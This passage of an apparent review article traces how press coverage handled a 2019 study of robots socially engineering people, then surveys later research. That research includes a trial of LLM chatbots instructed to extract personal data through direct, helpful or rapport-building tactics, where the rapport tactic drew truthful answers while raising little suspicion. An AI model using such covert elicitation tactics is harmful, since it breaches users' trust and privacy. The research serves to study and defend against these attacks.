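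Elsewhere, though, Verdict went beyond its source. It reported that everyone who entered the building needed a swipe card, when the lower floors were open to the public. Kaspersky had assumed that attackers could hack social robots, but Verdict stated that such robots are "often not terribly difficult to hack". It said this was because their makers neglect security in favour of better social interaction, unlike the makers of some robots that could do more immediate harm. IOActive's findings suggest otherwise, as the company had also broken into industrial robot arms, disabled their safety features and warned that the arms were powerful enough to fracture a skull.

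Much of the remaining coverage was Kaspersky's own text. Gadgerss published a Spanish version the day after the release, BitMat ran one in Italian, and IT-Online in South Africa printed the English text with small changes. Global Security Mag, a French trade site, carried a shorter English version, credited to Kaspersky, without the statements by Galov and Belpaeme. The figures on all four sites came from one press release, so their repetition is not independent confirmation. The reprints also repeated the release's omissions, and BitMat changed "around 50" participants to 50.

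Cyware gave a fuller summary because it drew on the full report. It described all three tests and mentioned that staff at the door had strict instructions to let nobody in. But it left out the pizza box, which had produced the biggest change in people's behaviour, and credited the research to Kaspersky without mentioning Ghent University. It also gave no sample sizes, so its statement that all the participants inserted the USB stick sounds more impressive than it should for a test with only four participants.

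The Primicias article probably dates from January 2020 or later, because its photograph shows a robot from a trade fair held that month. The photograph came from Reuters, but it is unclear whether Primicias interviewed Emm itself or got his statements from a news agency. The article contains two errors about the door test. It explains "mixed-use building" as homes and offices, but the building housed a library, a technology incubator and a research institute. It also says that most people refused the robot entry, but only four of the 20 refused, while eight ignored it. Kaspersky's release may have led to this mistake, because it reported that 40% let the robot in but did not say what the others had done.

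Primicias made a third, more misleading error in the same article when it said the researchers had confirmed that robots are more persuasive the more they resemble humans. Belpaeme had offered this as a general remark, and the experiment never tested it.

No large international news organisation appears to have covered the study. None of the outlets described here gave the sample size of any single test or reported that a hidden person had been speaking through the robot. They also quoted no experts from outside the project. Emm was the only person quoted who had not already appeared in the release, and he worked for Kaspersky.

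## Later and larger tests of the same claims, 2020 to 2026

After 2020, other researchers tested most of the claims that Kaspersky and the Ghent team had made, usually one at a time. Most of their samples were larger, and some of their studies included the comparisons that the Ghent experiment lacked.

### Giving personal information to a robot

The largest of the later tests with a physical robot took place in 2023 at a free science festival in Barcelona. In *How do people intend to disclose personal information to a social robot*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues describe how 113 adult visitors used ARI, a social robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI recommended restaurants and offered to take a selfie with each visitor. To do so, it asked questions on its touchscreen, each with a "No answer" option. Some questions were trivial, such as what theme of restaurant people liked. Others asked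 how much they spent on a meal, whether they had food allergies and whether anyone with them had a disability.

Of the 113 visitors, 111 answered every question. The other two answered 18 of 23 and 21 of 22. The paper's statement that 98% disclosed information "to some extent" understates the result, since everyone disclosed something and 98% answered every question.

They contrast this with the 6.2% of participants (seven people) who said they were willing to disclose personal information to the robot. The contrast is weaker than it looks. Participants filled in that questionnaire after interacting with the robot, so it cannot show what they had "initially intended". Another 60% gave answers near the middle of the scale, which suggests indifference more than reluctance. Someone who has just told a robot that they like Italian food also may not consider that personal information.

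In the questionnaire, people who trusted the robot with information said they were more willing to disclose it, and people who saw more risk said they were less willing. All the factors together explained only a fifth of the variation in reported willingness. None of them could have predicted what people actually did, because almost everyone answered ARI's questions, including visitors who distrusted it.

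In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, the same team asked whether warnings would make people more careful. They compared two groups of the same 113 visitors instead of running a new experiment. One group had seen a privacy warning before each of the most sensitive questions. The warnings did not reduce disclosure. The warned group answered practically 100% of its questions and the other group 99.5% (p = 0.23), so both of the people who skipped any questions had apparently received no warning. Aryania and colleagues noticed that some participants answered quickly and ignored the warnings.

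The paper's breakdown by sensitivity is harder to trust. It reports that 59% of high-privacy questions were answered with warnings and 56% without. But people who answered every question they saw must also have answered every sensitive one, so these percentages cannot fit the paper's own definition. They may include follow-up questions that the robot never asked, such as which food a person without allergies was allergic to. The only significant difference was for low-privacy questions, with 89% answered with warnings and 95% without. That difference may only mean that the two groups got different follow-ups, and the abstract reverses its direction.

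The abstract also claims that people accepted the robot more when it gave warnings. This claim is based on the questionnaire model, which explained 38% of the variation in the warned group's intentions and 8% in the other group's. Those percentages measure how predictable people's answers were, not how favourable. Average willingness to disclose was almost the same in both groups.

The main limitation for security purposes is that participants had a sensible reason to answer most of the questions. Telling a restaurant guide about a nut allergy is useful in a way that telling a stranger's robot the make of your first car is not obviously so. The participants had also volunteered and signed a consent form. As in Ghent, the researchers did not test the same questions on an ordinary tablet, although ARI was working much like a tablet with a body.

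People were more divided when a robot made a more suspicious request. Rossi, Koay and Rossi, in *Evaluating People's Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robot's Appearance* (2023), showed 54 people online first-person videos of entering a university building and meeting Pepper at reception. Pepper asked to see an identity document and then to take their photograph. About 56% said they would show the document and 57% agreed to the photograph, although 89% rated identity documents as highly sensitive.

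Pepper wore a leather jacket, a striped vest with a police-style hat, or no outfit. The outfit made no detectable difference to either decision. (The paper reports a nearly significant p = 0.06 for the document, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.67.) With 17 to 19 people per outfit, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The setting may also have made the robot credible without a disguise. Most participants took it for security staff, and many of those who complied explained that universities check people's identity. At the doors in Ghent and at Harvard, nothing about the setting explained why a robot needed to come in, so the food could make more of a difference.

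Rossi and colleagues also asked what participants would do if a human made the same request. For the identity document, 46% said they would have shown it and another 46% were unsure, though nobody in the study handed over a real document. These figures cannot be compared with the 56% who would have shown it to the robot, because participants could not answer "unsure" when deciding about the robot. Some people preferred a human because they could ask what would happen to their data, or because a person could not record the document just by looking at it.

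### Extracting information without a hidden operator

In the Ghent experiment, a person supplied Pepper's half of the conversation. Nobody knew in 2019 whether software could do as well, and the best evidence so far comes from text chatbots. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of chatbots that ran on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The researchers recruited and paid the 502 participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants.

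The team combined three models with four sets of instructions to make 12 chatbots. Each participant talked to one of them about any topic they liked, and knew only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. The control group's chatbots had ordinary instructions, while the others were instructed to collect personal data in one of three ways.

The researchers measured disclosure with a separate program that counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories from names to card numbers. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also compared some participants' statements with the details Prolific held about them, and confirmed that 40 people who had admitted giving false information had done so.

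| Chatbot | How it behaved | Personal data obtained | People confirmed to have lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted normally | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal data | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Helped, sympathised, shared stories, then asked | Less than those two, far more than ordinary | 4 |

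Every difference in the amount of data collected was significant (p < 0.001) except the one between the direct and user-benefit chatbots. The reciprocal chatbots collected less than the other two malicious kinds, which complicates the study's best-known conclusion, that strategies based on rapport worked best. But people lied to them less and were less likely to notice what they were doing. Participants rated them as the least risky of the malicious chatbots and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones. One person who talked to a direct chatbot felt "interrogated", while nobody reported discomfort with a reciprocal one. An attacker who wants to reset somebody's password needs true answers and an unsuspecting victim, so the reciprocal approach is probably the most dangerous.

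The news release, King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), said that malicious chatbots can make people reveal "up to 12.5 times more", a more striking figure that does not appear in the paper and that the release does not explain. Presumably it compares one of the most successful malicious chatbots with an ordinary one. Most conversations with ordinary chatbots contained almost no personal information, so the ratio could be very large even if people told the malicious chatbot little. The figure also includes false information that people gave.

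Zhan's team also made a smaller comparison relevant to David Emm's claim that people tell devices things they would not write on a form. They offered 50 further people an optional web form, supposedly to personalise a chatbot. Only 12 (24%) entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. With the two chatbots most effective at eliciting personal information, 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 people disclosed something. One participant who had asked for honeymoon advice ended up saying that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still disapproved.

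The comparison is somewhat biased towards the chatbots. The form had a skip button, and the researchers picked the two best-performing chatbots after seeing the results. They also excluded 30 people from the main study for barely interacting with their chatbot, while still counting people who ignored the form. But 30 exclusions out of 600 cannot account for a gap between 24% and more than 90%, so Emm was probably right that conversation gets people to reveal more than a form does.

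Zhan and colleagues presented this work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They used open models that were modest even then. The largest of the three obtained significantly more data than the other two, so better models may well obtain more. Some people complained, though, that the largest model asked too many questions at once.

The trial shows that software can do the verbal part of the Ghent operator's job, but not that a robot running the same software would get the same answers. Participants typed in private, on their own devices, to a chatbot with no face or voice. A robot in the room might make people more talkative or more wary. It would also have to understand speech, which is hard in a busy place. The Barcelona team switched off ARI's speech recognition and used the touchscreen because they expected too much noise from a crowd of over 1,000. The details people most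 often gave the chatbots were their age, hobbies and country, which are less useful for resetting a password than what the Ghent participant gave away.

### When friendliness backfires

Researchers have since put language models into physical robots. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes a robot that works without an operator and responds to what people tell it with remarks such as "oh no...". The researchers built it to test whether attentive listening leads people to disclose more. Their purpose is benign, since a care robot may need people to confide in it, but the technique would be just as useful to an attacker.

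A student project at Cardiff University is a direct successor to the Ghent conversation test. In *Social Engineering with Pepper Robot*, Motley (2025) set out to program Pepper to draw out answers to security questions, such as the name of a first pet, and to assess how likely people were to be tricked. The published project description contains no results.

Rapport does not always increase disclosure. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), an experiment built around a collaborative task, people disclosed less to a robot that shared more from its fictional past conversations than to one that shared less. One participant said the robot was "just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on". The researchers offer this as one possible reason for the result. It is plausible, because a robot that repeats other people's stories gives listeners reason to expect that it will repeat theirs.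 Zhan's reciprocal chatbots also told such stories, and a few participants found them inauthentic, but those chatbots promised confidentiality.

Human-like behaviour can have another drawback. According to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, researchers at Drexel University found that Pepper's errors reduced people's trust in it and reliance on it whether or not it used social gestures. In exploratory results, people seemed to take the expressive version's mistakes more personally, as if someone had let them down. Belpaeme's remark that more human-like robots are generally more persuasive could still be true, because trust after a mistake is a different matter. But the study suggests that a hijacked robot would lose some of its advantage once it began to behave oddly. In Salem's earlier experiment, however, people complied about as often with a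 malfunctioning robot as with one that worked properly.

### No repeat of the door test

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Ghent door test since 2020. The closest later experiment is probably *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, which Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues ran in a university library in Nevada in April and May 2022. As in Ghent, a hidden operator drove the robot. The researchers asked students to help test its navigation by following it and delivering packages wherever it stopped. There were 26 completed trials and 10 more in which the participants delivered nothing.

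On one route, used in 14 of the trials, the last stop was an emergency exit. The robot beeped and waited, and no participant opened the door. When it nudged the door instead, three people thought it was broken. Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust the robot, but it had never asked them to open anything. In a separate experiment, participants did not understand that they were supposed to open a door unless the robot told them so aloud. Pepper in Ghent and the robot Booth and colleagues used at Harvard both made their requests in words.

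At a more informative stop, the robot halted outside an open common room that might have been private, and participants had to decide whether to carry the package in. Without a label, 2 of 11 individuals and both groups went in. With a label, 5 of 7 individuals and all five groups did. The samples are tiny, and the labelled trials took place later, on a different route and sometimes with a robot that talked. Still, the pattern resembles the one at Harvard for both individuals and groups.

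An unexplained favour seems to have the opposite effect. In *Too good to be true* (2024), researchers had a robot or a person call out to passers-by who did not know they were in a study. The experimenter sat a few metres away with his back turned, pretending to be a student at work. People rejected free gifts from the robot because they inferred bad intentions.

### Taking control of newer robots

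The evidence that attackers can take over commercial robots has become stronger since 2019. In February 2024, Kaspersky reported that flaws in an internet-connected educational robot could have let a stranger start a video call with a child without the parents' knowledge. The manufacturer fixed the flaws after Kaspersky contacted it. This case was much closer to the scenario of a trusted household robot than anything in the 2019 announcement, because the family already owned the robot and it was designed to talk to children.

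The most serious findings on humanoids concern Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a critical flaw in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to set up the robots. The flaw can let an attacker run commands on them, and it affects three humanoid models (the G1, H1 and R1) and two of the company's four-legged robots.

The G1 also raises the problem Emm described, of a machine that passes on information without anyone hijacking it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes tests in September 2025 in which the robot connected to servers in China within seconds of starting up and sent them a report every five minutes, without notifying its user. The paper calls the robot a mobile surveillance system. The reports cover the robot's physical condition, surroundings and operation. They are less revealing than a transcript of a conversation would be, but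 a company that puts the robot in its offices would want to know about them.

ROS, the software on which Securelist had based its argument, has also changed. Its developers ended support for the last release of the first version in May 2025, so anyone who still uses it no longer gets official security fixes. That gives robot builders a strong reason to move to ROS 2, though it doesn't show how many have. ROS 2 also doesn't make a whole robot secure. The G1's software is compatible with ROS 2, but the critical flaw was in the robot's Bluetooth set-up. An attacker has to be near the robot to exploit such a flaw, which is much harder in a locked laboratory than in a lobby where the robot greets visitors.
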